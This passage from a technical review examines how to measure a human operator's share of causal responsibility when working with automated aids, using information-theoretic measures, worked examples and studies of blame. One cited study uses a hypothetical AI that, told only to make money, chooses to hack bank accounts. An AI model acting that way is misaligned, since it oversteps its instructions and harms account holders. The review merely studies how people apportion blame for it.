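The second incident involves a smaller loss and a more plausible alert. The operator, tired after a busy shift, remembers that someone filled the tank some hours ago and flushes it. The dairy loses 400 litres, worth 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and the two managers now held him only partly responsible, while the production worker still held him fully responsible. Because the size of the loss and the plausibility of the alert changed together, we can't tell which made the judgements more lenient.

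In the third incident, the operator suspects a false alert, climbs up to check, and finds the tank empty. The delay costs 750 shekels. This is the only incident in which he departs from the model's best policy, yet most of the five thought he had acted correctly. The quality assurance manager said she always prefers a check when there is any doubt. The supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held him responsible for the loss.

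An operator who expects his managers to react like this has a personal reason to check more often, because a ruined tank damages his reputation far more than a short delay does. Douer and colleagues mention this damage but leave it out of the calculation. It would have to be very large to change the result. If a suspicion is right nine times in ten, checking would pay only if a wrong flush cost more than about 330,000 shekels.

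Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. Each job had only one representative, so any difference between the operator's and the financial officer's answers could reflect their personalities rather than their jobs. The question is also ambiguous. The dairy makes the operator responsible for choosing the right response to an alert, and someone who calls him "fully responsible for the losses" may mean that making this choice was his job. That would be a judgement about role responsibility, which he could have even if his causal share were zero.

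Harsh judgements also occur outside this dairy. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that the public blames these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. Participants separately rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were. They also rated how aware of the situation the driver would be and whether the driver could take control in time.

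### Dividing responsibility between people and AI

People can assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that asked 1,801 people about a two-member team handling loan applications at a bank. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the human and the teammate on a slider from 0 to 100. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when it was another employee.

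One of the studies also compared actors with observers. People who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 55.6 points when paired with an AI and 45.3 when paired with a colleague. People who judged someone called Jo gave Jo 64.1 points with an AI and 55.1 with a colleague. Observers assigned about 9 points more than actors whether or not the team included an AI. If managers judge operators more harshly than operators judge themselves, automation may not be the reason.

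Participants thought that the AI had less freedom to choose than a human colleague would have, and this perceived difference accounted for about 44 percent of the effect in the study that measured it. Since the stories gave no information about what either member had done, the ratings show whom people hold responsible by default, but are not evidence that people misjudge contributions they can observe.

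The effect may also be limited to stories about harm at work. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people play a modified dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Participants decided jointly with either another person or a machine, and the type of partner did not change how responsible or guilty they felt.

People also care a great deal about who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a theft from bank accounts involving a user and an AI, and asked people to rate each separately as a cause, from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, people rated the user higher than the AI (82 to 62). When the user only told it to make money and the AI chose hacking, they rated the AI higher (80 to 51).

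When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order to hack and a person carried it out, people rated the person at about 84 and the AI at about 56. The person's role resembles that of an operator who follows an aid's recommendations, and an operator who always did so would have a ResQu share of zero. People evidently judge the person by a different standard, and Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse. The example is extreme, since hacking bank accounts is obviously wrong. An inspector who follows a reliable light has no comparable reason to refuse.

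Milder cases give similar results. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how responsible members of a club were for the result of a vote. Some members had received advice from a mentor, which they followed 70 percent of the time. Mentors averaged 8.3, independent voters 7.3, and advised voters 7.1. The difference between independent and advised voters was no longer reliable in a follow-up analysis. People gave the mentors extra responsibility without taking much away from the voters they had influenced.

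Following an AI's advice does not seem to excuse people much either. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, participants left most of the responsibility with decision-makers who followed selfish advice. They shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (37.8) than to an AI adviser (35.7).

People can still hold someone less responsible when an automated assistant is involved. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver whose car has a warning assistant and asked for ratings from −100 to 100. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points lower if an AI assistant had been active than if it had been switched off, and rated the assistant 47 points higher. In a second study, the researchers described the same device without calling it AI, and people rated it 14 points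 lower when it was active than when it was off.

Longin and colleagues conclude that only an AI shares responsibility with the driver. The device's ratings clearly support this, but the driver's ratings support it less strongly, because they were also 17 points lower with the active device that was not called AI. Even with an active AI, people rated the driver's responsibility 68 points higher than the assistant's after a crash, but they gave the two about equal credit when there was no crash. Neither the label "AI" nor the outcome would affect the ResQu measure if the driver's responses to the warnings stayed the same.

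Blame also depends on norms. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, in which people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether human or machine. At the dairy, the supervisor and managers criticised the operator for acting without consulting anyone, which is also a complaint about a norm. A person's formal position may matter too. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

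Asking explicitly about causation does not always separate it from blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes studies of cars in which a human and a machine share control. Participants' ratings of blame and causal responsibility did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. In Carro and Lagnado's study, by contrast, people gave the AI that obeyed the user's order a rating of 62 for causing the theft but only 47 for blame.

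Douer and Meyer suggest correcting operators' and managers' impressions by regularly showing them the measured human share and how accurate the person and the aid are. They did not test this suggestion. The feedback might help a manager who overestimates how much an operator contributes. It would probably do less to persuade a manager who knows that the operator always follows the alerts and believes the operator should have questioned a particular alert.

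## Can the measure be applied to one past decision, or to a changing situation?

The human share is an average over many cases, so it gives little information about any one of them. With the accurate aid, the less accurate inspector's predicted share of 0.12 is an average over the many parts on which her decision matches the light's recommendation and the few on which she overrules it. If a customer complains about one defective part, an investigator who knows only the 0.12 can't tell whether she overruled the light on that part.

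Douer and Meyer open their 2023 paper with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through unauthorised dealing by a trader in London. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Systems that detect fraud raise many false alarms, so ignoring a warning is not always a mistake. Whether these people deserved to lose their jobs depends partly on what else they knew at the time.

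Responsibility is easy to determine in some single cases. If a car brakes by itself in an emergency, for example, the driver contributed nothing to the braking. When a person chose the action, Douer and Meyer propose one measure of the person's share in forming the belief behind the decision and another of how reasonable the action was given that belief.

### Who supplied the information

The first measure compares three beliefs about the case. One uses only the aid's output, another uses only what the operator observed, and the third combines the two by Bayes' rule. All three start from the base rate. The operator's contribution is

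D(combined, aid alone) / [D(combined, aid alone) + D(combined, operator alone)],

where D is the distance between two beliefs. If the combined belief is the same as the aid's, the operator's evidence added nothing and her contribution is 0. If it is the same as the belief from her own evidence, the aid added nothing and her contribution is 1.

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. To calculate it for beliefs P and Q, first average them to get a third distribution, M. Then

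D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))].

The expression under the root equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q. The distance is 0 when the two beliefs are identical and 1 when they have no possibility in common.

In the published example, one case in five is a signal. The aid has a sensitivity of 2.0 and the operator 1.5. The aid classifies a case as a signal, but the operator sees strong evidence of noise and dismisses the case, which turns out to be a signal.

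In the calculation, readings average 0 for noise and 1.5 for a signal, so the operator's reading of −1.5 is low even for noise. It is about 29 times as likely for noise as for a signal, whereas the aid's classification is about 10 times as likely for a signal as for noise.

| Information used | Odds of a signal | Probability of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.25 | 20% |
| Aid's classification | 0.25 × 10.2 = 2.55 | 72% |
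| Operator's reading | 0.25 / 29.2 = 0.0086 | 1% |
| Both | 2.55 / 29.2 = 0.087 | 8% |

To find the distance between the combined belief and the aid's, we first average 8 and 72 percent, which gives 40 percent, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two beliefs have entropies of 0.403 and 0.858 bits, or 0.630 on average. The difference is 0.340, and its square root, 0.58, is the distance. The same steps give 0.16 for the distance between the combined belief and the operator's own. Her contribution is therefore 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79 percent, even though the aid is the better detector.

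This reading was unusually clear, and its clarity matters more here than the operator's general ability. With the same reading, a more sensitive operator can even contribute less. If her reading and her sensitivity are both 1.5, she has seen a typical signal. If her sensitivity is 3, the average signal gives a reading of 3, so 1.5 is halfway between the averages for noise and signal. The reading doesn't help her tell them apart, and her contribution is 0.

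### Was it a reasonable thing to do?

The second measure compares the expected utility of the action the operator chose with that of the best action available:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best).

Douer and Meyer score an action by dividing its softmax probability by that of the best action, so the best action always scores 1. The softmax function converts utilities into probabilities of choosing each action. They use it because a rule of always choosing the best action would treat a slightly worse choice as completely wrong. In one of their examples, the two actions have such similar expected payoffs that their softmax probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44. The slightly worse action scores 0.44 / 0.56, or about 78 percent.

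In the example of the dismissed signal, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. (One line of the paper omits the minus sign from the last payoff, but the calculations include it.) With an 8 percent probability of a signal, the expected payoffs are

acting on the alert: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

dismissing it: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6.

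Dismissing the alert therefore scores 1. Acting on it scores e^−16, which is practically 0. The operator's decision was fully reasonable, although it lost 20 points. In the long run, 8 percent of cases with this evidence will be signals, and a rational operator will miss all of them.

A court has to keep the two results separate in a legal dispute. Douer and Meyer discuss comparative responsibility, a doctrine under which courts divide damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions. A court that made the operator pay 79 percent of the damages based on the first measure would be penalising her for having good evidence and using it properly. The second measure is closer to what lawyers ask about negligence, but it measures the quality of a choice, not causal responsibility.

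### The complaint about the defective part

These measures can be applied to the inspector's decision to accept a defective part under a green light. Suppose her d′ is 1 and she uses the accurate aid. The results depend on the length she perceived, given here in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves.

| How long the part looked | Probability of a defect, from the light | From her eyes | From both | Her contribution | Reasonableness of accepting |
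|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (very short) | 9% | 8% | 1% | 51% | 1 |
| 0 (middling) | 9% | 40% | 9% | 0% | 1 |
| +1 (long) | 9% | 64% | 21% | 27% | 1 |
| +3 (extremely long) | 9% | 93% | 66% | 64% | 0.28 |

If the part looked about average in length, looking at it gave her no information, and the light accounts for the whole change from the base rate. If it looked extremely long, she should have rejected it despite the light.

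But the 64 percent in the last row assumes that she combined both pieces of evidence perfectly. Someone who had done so would have rejected the part, so the figure can't describe what she actually did. Perhaps she pressed "Accept" because the light was green, without looking at the part. Her real contribution to the belief would then have been zero, yet the formula would still give 64 percent for a part of that length. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the first measure is a benchmark for a rational person. It shows how much her evidence *should* have contributed, so an investigator can use it to help judge whether she neglected that evidence, but not as a finding about her influence.

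In the first row, the light and her eyes separately give almost the same probability, so her contribution is about half. It would be exactly half if they matched. Either source would have been enough for her to accept the part, much as any one of the three marksmen's shots would have been enough to kill. An equal split is a defensible convention for such cases, but the human share uses a different one, which credits the automation with whatever its records also reveal. The formula is undefined when neither source gives any information, because all three beliefs then equal the base rate and it becomes 0/0. Douer and Meyer's rule that equal beliefs give a contribution of 0.5 would credit the inspector with half of a belief to which she added nothing.

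Equal shares can also hide how little either source mattered. In the first row, both distances from the combined belief are only about 0.15. Douer and Meyer recommend reporting the distances as well as the ratio, so an investigator can see when either source alone would have led to nearly the same belief.

A person can also contribute to a belief without affecting the action. In the third row, what the inspector saw raised the probability of a defect from 9 to 21 percent, so her contribution was 27 percent. But rejecting a part is worthwhile only if that probability is above 40 percent, so she would have accepted it based on the light alone. Averaged over all the parts she might inspect, her contribution to the belief is roughly a quarter, about twice her human share of 0.12. The single-event measure therefore captures a different quantity from the human share.

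The hardest input to obtain is what the operator saw. Douer and Meyer suggest that investigators could assess the UBS employees from the fraud system's error rates and the employees' general ability to detect fraud, but their formula also requires the evidence those employees had about this particular trader. In the table, the inspector's contribution ranges from 0 to 64 percent even though her ability stays the same. A log of lights and button presses doesn't record how a part looked, and the inspector may remember it differently after learning that it was defective.

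### Points, shekels and thousands of shekels

A more basic problem is that the reasonableness measure depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs in the published example by ten shrinks the gap between the two expected payoffs from 16 to 1.6. The reasonableness of acting on the alert then rises from practically 0 to e^−1.6, or 0.20, although the situation is the same. A rational operator would make the same choice in both versions, because dividing every payoff by the same number leaves their order and relative sizes unchanged.

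The factory's payoffs are a tenth of those in the example. An inspector who accepts a part that she *knows* is defective gets −2 points when she could have had +1, so her choice scores e^−3, or 0.05. Rejecting a part that she knows is intact scores 0.14. With the example's payoffs, both choices would score practically zero. The 0.28 in the table above also depends on the size of the payoffs, and would be about 0.000003 if they were ten times larger.

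Douer and Meyer observe that most actions in their graphs score close to 0 or 1 and attribute this to the exponential function. The size of the payoffs matters just as much. With their payoffs, the worse action scores above 5 percent only if the probability of a signal is between about 34 and 46 percent. With payoffs a tenth as large, it scores about 5 percent or more whatever the operator believes that probability to be.

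The same difficulty arises with money, because an investigator could change the verdict by changing the unit in which costs are expressed. When the dairy operator suspected a false alert, the expected cost was about 11 shekels for flushing the tank and 748 for climbing up to check. With costs in shekels, checking scores e^−737, so it looks entirely unreasonable. With costs in thousands of shekels, it scores 0.48.

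Researchers who use the softmax function usually multiply the utilities by a scale factor, which they estimate from how consistently people choose the better option. Douer and Meyer leave this factor at 1. Estimating it would remove the arbitrariness, but the score would then depend partly on how erratically the people in the data chose. A simpler approach is to report the expected loss from the choice. For the dairy operator, this is 737 shekels, or 0.737 thousand shekels, and the change of unit does not affect its meaning.

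The investigator also has to decide whose payoffs to use. Douer and Meyer use the payoffs the person attaches to the outcomes. A bank employee who fears a supervisor's anger more than a fraud might then act reasonably by ignoring an alert, even if ignoring it was bad for the bank. To judge whether she met the duties of her job, the investigator would need to use the payoffs that the bank or the law expected her to apply.

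### Decisions that change as they unfold

Many accidents develop over a series of decisions. An operator may form an opinion, receive an alert, look again and change her mind, while the evidence improves or she becomes tired. The human share assumes that the underlying probabilities stay constant, and the two single-event measures describe only one moment. Douer and Meyer call for an extension that would cover how long a decision takes and how that time affects people's dependence on the system.

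One action in a sequence can also affect later ones, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of an action in a sequence that has already happened among the agents and the variables that describe their environment. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) focuses on one operator and an automated aid. It calculates how strongly the automation influences the operator's decision and derives the operator's causal responsibility from that.

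Their model uses causation strength, which is broadly how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. The simplest of several ways to express it is to compare the probability of the effect with and without the cause. For example, with an intact part and the accurate aid, the probability that a rational inspector with d′ = 1 will reject the part is 1 percent if the light is green and 93 percent if it is red. For an inspector with d′ = 2.3, it rises only from 2 to 38 percent.

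A comparison of this kind needs only the probabilities that apply at the moment of the decision. These can change from one decision to the next, so behaviour doesn't have to be stable over a long period. Meyer says the dynamic models cover settings where probabilities, payoffs or information change over time. The investigator still needs a model of how the operator decides, because a single decision doesn't show what she would have done if the light had been different.

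Saad and Meyer applied their model to an operator who repeatedly sorts a case into one of two categories. They found that automation must be highly sensitive to have much influence, but that an operator who is highly sensitive herself is unlikely to move from her original position, however good the automation is.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a rational operator's share approaches 0 as the aid becomes perfect, probably because the two calculations count different things. With the factory's payoffs, an inspector with d′ = 3 judges 93 percent of parts correctly by eye, so even a perfect aid could change only 7 percent of her initial judgements. For an inspector with d′ = 1, it could change 31 percent. But if both inspectors knew that the aid was perfect, their final choices would match the light every time, and both would have a human share of 0. An analysis that includes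 the operator's original position can distinguish an inspector who changed her mind because of the light from one whose initial judgement already matched it.

### The responsibility cliff

Saad and Meyer also found that a change in the operator's sensitivity, for example from fatigue, can greatly alter her causal responsibility. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". The original ResQu model already has a steep stretch of this kind. With the accurate aid, a rational inspector has the following theoretical responsibility:

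| Inspector's d′ | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

An inspector who starts her shift with d′ = 1.5 and ends it with d′ = 1 loses more than half of her share of responsibility, although her job and authority stay the same. If d′ falls to 0.7, she contributes almost nothing. A factory that calculated her share from her morning performance would seriously overstate it for the late afternoon.

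These figures assume that she knows how tired she is and relies more on the light as a result. Suppose instead that fatigue makes her perception of length less precise, but she keeps using the same cutoffs as in the morning. Her share then rises from 0.31 to 0.54, because her less precise eyesight makes her overrule the light more often. Her expected score falls from 74.5 to 62.6 points per 100 parts, but it would be 70.7 if she adjusted to her fatigue. Whether a tired operator's share drops sharply therefore depends on whether she notices that she is tired, and an operator whose share stays high may be more dangerous than one whose share drops.

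An experiment in Saad (2024), *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision-Making Events*, supports the idea that such self-assessments matter. In it, 120 people did a dynamic categorisation task online and rated their responsibility for the outcomes. The model generally predicted their responsibility, but with systematic deviations that Saad attributes to how people perceived their own sensitivity and the automation's. Some departed from the best policy and overestimated how much they had contributed. The students in the factory task had likewise relied too much on their own judgement when the aid was much better than they were.

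Saad also identifies "first decision stickiness", the tendency of an initial decision to influence later ones. In a sequence, this could raise the human contribution for reasons unrelated to the quality of the person's evidence. An operator who commits to an answer before seeing the aid's advice may keep it when an operator with the same evidence but no earlier commitment would choose differently. Asking people to record their own judgement first, to keep them involved, might therefore increase their influence without improving the decisions.

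The way a factory describes the automation's role can also change how inspectors behave. In the original model, an inspector who decides with advice and one who supervises a machine have the same share if they make the same decisions. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether people behave the same way in both roles. In a signal detection experiment with 400 participants, people who supervised automation that made the decisions tended to contribute less than people whom the automation only advised. The predictions of their model, which they had adapted to account for the automation's role, generally matched what people did. If the factory makes its inspectors supervisors of the mechanical arm, their influence will probably shrink, even if they can still stop the arm every time.

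## Does the human share measure causal influence?

The human share measures how hard the final action is to predict from the automation's records, not how much the person influenced the action. An aid's output can predict an operator's choice without affecting it if both have detected the same defect. The share therefore understates the influence of a competent operator who works beside an accurate aid. In addition, an operator who guesses has a share of 100 percent, and the shares of two partners need not add up to 100 percent.

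### Agreement without influence

Suppose an operator and an aid classify the same cases, half of which are signals. Each is right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The operator makes the final decision and never looks at the aid's output.

They agree in 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02 percent, of cases. Someone who knows the aid's classification is therefore left with

−(0.9802 × log₂ 0.9802) − (0.0198 × log₂ 0.0198) ≈ 0.14 bits

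of uncertainty about her action. The action's entropy is 1 bit, so her share is 14 percent, although she alone decided every case.

She isn't behaving irrationally either. When she and the aid disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced, so she loses nothing by trusting herself if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She would be just as accurate if she always copied the aid, but her share would then be 0. A measure of influence should put these two operators at opposite ends of the scale, but their human shares differ by only 14 points.

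The gap shrinks further as both detectors improve. An operator who ignores the aid has a share of 0.68 if both are right 90 percent of the time, and 0.02 if both are right 99.9 percent of the time. The same effect explains why the perfect factory inspector's share is 0.55 with the accurate aid, and why the Wisconsin judge's share was below 1 even when the judge never saw the tool's recommendation.

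The best defense of the 14 percent figure is that it is reasonable if the share means the person's *unique* contribution, which is how Douer and Meyer define it. If the operator went home and the aid took over, 98 actions in 100 would stay the same. A manager deciding whether to staff the post would want to know that. But Douer and Meyer also present the share as a measure of causal responsibility, and an operator who could be replaced can still influence what happens. If she makes a mistake, she can't excuse it by saying that a machine she ignored would probably have made the same decision.

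### Setting the light instead of watching it

We could find out whether the light influences the inspector by changing it and seeing what she does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(x | do(y)) for the probability of x when someone *sets* Y to y, and P(x | y) for its probability when someone only *observes* y. The operator who ignores the aid calls a case a signal with probability 0.98 when we observe that the aid has called it one, but with probability 0.5 when we make the aid call a randomly chosen case a signal.

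Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, built a measure on this difference. They compare it to tracing a river by adding dye that does not occur in the water naturally. Their information flow from the aid's output Y to the action X is

I(Y → X) = Σ p(y) Σ p(x | do(y)) log₂ [p(x | do(y)) / Σ p(y′) p(x | do(y′))],

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the outputs y′ the aid could give. It is the mutual information we would find if we set the aid's output at random, keeping each output as common as before. If the operator ignores the aid, p(x | do(y)) is 0.5 whatever y is. The fraction is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and no information flows from the aid to her. An interventional version of the human share is one minus this flow divided by the entropy of the action under random outputs. It gives 100 percent to the operator who ignores the aid and 0 to the one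 who copies it.

The change also matters for the rational inspectors. Suppose the factory shuffles the accurate aid's lights among the parts without telling the inspector, who keeps using the same cutoffs.

| Inspector | Share from an ordinary log | Share with shuffled lights |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| d′ = 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Perfect | 0.55 | 1 |

With shuffled lights, the inspector with d′ = 2.3 rejects 62 percent of red-lit parts and 26 percent of green-lit ones, compared with 87 and 7 percent when the lights are not shuffled. Most of the original association between the light and her choice arose because both depended on the part itself. The light does determine most decisions for the inspector with d′ = 1, so her share stays low.

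Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat each causal link as a wire. To measure its strength, they cut the wire and feed the open end random values that occur with the same frequencies as the real ones. They then calculate how much this changes the joint probabilities of all the variables. In one example, older people request a vaccine more often, but it works less well for them. Cutting the link between wanting the vaccine and getting infected amounts to giving out the same number of doses at random.

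Let J be the operator's own judgement of a case, and suppose that J and the aid's output together determine the action. The numerator of the human share then equals the conditional mutual information between J and the action, given the aid's output. Janzing and colleagues prove that the strength of the causal link from J to the action is this conditional information plus a correction that is never negative, so the numerator understates the strength whenever the correction is positive. For the operator who ignores the aid, the conditional information is 0.14 bits and the correction is 0.86 bits. Her judgement therefore has a strength of 1 bit, but the numerator includes only 0.14 bits of it.

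The correction is zero if the person's judgement and the aid's output are statistically independent. With a competent operator and a useful aid they never are, because both track the truth. Douer and Meyer assume only that the person's and the aid's *errors* are independent once the truth is known. That does not make the judgement and the output independent, so the correction is still needed.

### What an intervention costs

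A log of lights and actions is not enough to calculate the interventional share. Ay and Polani show why with two systems that produce identical records. In both, a fair random bit is copied to two variables, which could stand for an inspector's judgement and an aid's classification, so the two always agree. In the first system, the action follows the inspector's judgement. In the second, it follows their shared view when they agree and would be decided by a coin toss if they disagreed. When an intervention fixes the aid's output, 1 bit flows from the inspector to the action in the first system and only 0.31 bits in the second. The records cannot distinguish the systems because the systems differ only when the inspector and aid disagree, which never happens without intervention.

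An experiment could create such disagreements by shuffling the accurate aid's lights, but 48.5 percent of them would then be wrong instead of 12.5 percent. The inspector would soon notice and stop trusting the light, so the experiment would no longer measure how she normally uses it. Changing a few lights at random would disturb her less but take longer to give a precise answer. In a hospital, even a few changes would mean deliberately giving doctors false advice, so the experiment would have to use simulated patients. The bail trial doesn't supply the probabilities that the interventional share requires, because it randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation but not what the recommendation was.

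*Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* explains that observational data can replace the experiment if they include a suitable variable to adjust for. In the factory, the log could record the true state of each part for this purpose. We would find how often the inspector rejects defective and intact parts under each light colour, then average those rates for each colour, weighting them by the overall proportions of defective and intact parts. The figures above for shuffled lights come from this calculation.

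The adjustment works only if nothing else affects both the light and her judgement. A smear of oil might mislead both the camera and the inspector, and the calculation would then count their shared error as influence. Janzing and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes. They warn that their measure can require huge samples or strong assumptions, and that observation cannot show how a system responds to combinations that never occur. If an aid is right 99 percent of the time, 1,000 decisions contain only about 10 wrong outputs. That is enough to distinguish an operator who always copies the aid from one who ignores it, but not to measure partial reliance precisely.

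### Shares that add up to nothing, or to 200 percent

Douer and Meyer want to divide causal responsibility between people and machines, so the two shares should add up to the whole. We can check whether they do by applying the same formula to the aid, calculating its share as the uncertainty that remains about the action once the *person's* judgement is known.

Suppose signals and non-signals are equally common and the person and the aid always agree. Each predicts the action completely, so each has a share of 0, and neither seems to have contributed anything.

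Suppose the person and the aid make independent choices, each as random as a fair coin, and the system acts only if exactly one of them chooses "act". Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. A lamp with a switch at each end of a corridor often works this way, since flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. Knowing only one of the choices doesn't help us predict the action, so the person and the aid each have a share of 100 percent.

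The rational inspectors fall between these extremes. If we take the length each inspector perceives as the human variable, the aid's share is 0.86 and the inspector's is 0.12 when d′ = 1, which leaves about 2 percent of the action's entropy unassigned. For the inspector with d′ = 2.3, the shares are 0.33 and 0.47, which leaves about a fifth unassigned. For the perfect inspector, they are 0 and 0.55, which leaves 45 percent. The unassigned part grows as the inspector improves.

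Partial information decomposition accounts for the missing and surplus amounts. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced it to describe how several sources provide information about a target. With two sources, the information has four parts: one *unique* to the first source, one unique to the second, a *redundant* part available from either, and a *synergistic* part available only from both together.

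Let the sources be the person's judgement J and the aid's output Y, and let the target be the action Z. Write U(J) and U(Y) for the unique parts, R for the redundant part and S for the synergistic part. The basic equations, as Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set them out, are

I(Y;Z) = R + U(Y) and I(J;Z|Y) = U(J) + S.

If J and Y together fix the action, no uncertainty about Z remains once both are known. All the uncertainty that remains after learning Y must then be information that J can supply, so H(Z|Y) = I(J;Z|Y). Dividing by H(Z) gives

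human share = [U(J) + S] / H(Z).

The human share is therefore the person's unique information plus all the synergistic information. By the same steps, the aid's share is [U(Y) + S] / H(Z). Since the four parts add up to H(Z), the two shares add up to

1 + (S − R) / H(Z).

They make 100 percent only if synergy and redundancy happen to be equal. For the simple cases, the parts in bits are as follows.

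| Case | Unique to person | Unique to aid | Redundant | Synergistic | Person's share | Aid's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the aid, both 99% accurate | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 14% | 0% |
| They always agree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or of two fair choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer call their whole numerator the unique human share, but in the last row none of it is unique in this stricter sense. The human share assigns redundant information to the automation and synergistic information to the person. Both rules are conventions, and both matter in practice. Redundancy makes a system robust, as Riedl and Rosas point out, and synergy makes it fragile. An inspector whose judgement duplicates the aid's may have a share near zero and still be a valuable backup if the aid breaks down. If her share is 100 percent because of synergy, the action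 depends on both her and the aid.

One could reply to the whole objection that causal responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. If an action needs two people, each may be fully responsible for it. This is a defensible view of joint action, and it means that a total of 200 percent isn't a problem. The reply is less convincing for the pair who always agree, because few people would accept that no one was responsible for an action just because both parties favoured it.

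We could make the shares add up by using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the participants in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes when added. The person and the aid then get 50 percent each both when they always agree and under the exclusive-or rule, so the shares no longer distinguish a pair in which either member is dispensable from one in which neither is. *Decomposing Interventional Causality* makes this criticism of Shapley values in general. In the shared-evidence case, the method would also give 43 percent to an aid that the operator never looked at.

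Interventions don't make the shares add up either. Under the exclusive-or rule, setting the aid's output at random leaves the action as unpredictable as before, so Ay and Polani's information flow from the aid to the action is 0. If we also hold the person's choice fixed, the flow is 1 bit, because changing the aid's output always changes the action. Janzing and colleagues' method gives a strength of 1 bit to each link and 1 bit to the two together.

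Janzing and colleagues describe the opposite failure with a message sent as three identical copies, which the receiver decodes by majority vote. Cutting any one link changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0, but cutting all three destroys 1 bit. The same would be true of an operator and two aids that always agree and decide by majority, and it was true of the three police marksmen. A later paper, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended the strength of a link to be read as a contribution.

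### What a decomposition costs

The human share can be calculated without a decomposition. Splitting it into unique and synergistic information is harder, because the equations leave one quantity undetermined. In the table above, zeros in the data determine that quantity, as long as no part can be negative. In most real systems, the analyst must choose a definition of redundancy to determine it.

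Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least information that any source provides about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes. *Quantifying unique information* (2013) reports "serious flaws" in this measure and proposes another. Riedl and Rosas mostly use a simpler rule, which takes the smaller of the two sources' total information about the target. They acknowledge that it can find redundancy between unrelated sources. For example, if an inspector checks a part's length, an aid checks its weight, and the target is a record of both results, each source supplies 1 bit that the other lacks. But the rule counts 1 bit as redundant because it compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about.

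Adding a third source causes more serious problems. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that one well-motivated decomposition for two sources cannot be extended to more without producing negative parts. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses two fair coins, their exclusive-or, and a target that records all three. The target contains 2 bits, but the parts required by the two-source decompositions add up to more. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals.

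These results don't affect the human share, because it treats all the automation's variables as one source. But a hospital that wants separate figures for a doctor, a diagnostic aid and a triage system would have to combine two of the three or accept a division that lacks some property it ought to have.

Decomposing the effects of an intervention combines the two approaches. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) divides causal power this way, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) measures synergy when the sources are set independently. If the operator's judgement and the aid's output were set independently, the whole bit would be unique to the operator when she ignores her aid, but would remain synergistic under the exclusive-or rule. The combined method gives the most informative answer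 in both cases, but it requires the data for an intervention and a choice of definition.

### Full marks for tossing a coin

If an inspector decides on every part by tossing a coin, her decisions can't be predicted from the light, so her share is 100 percent. With the factory's payoffs, she can expect to lose 20 points per 100 parts, while an inspector who always obeys the accurate light earns 70.

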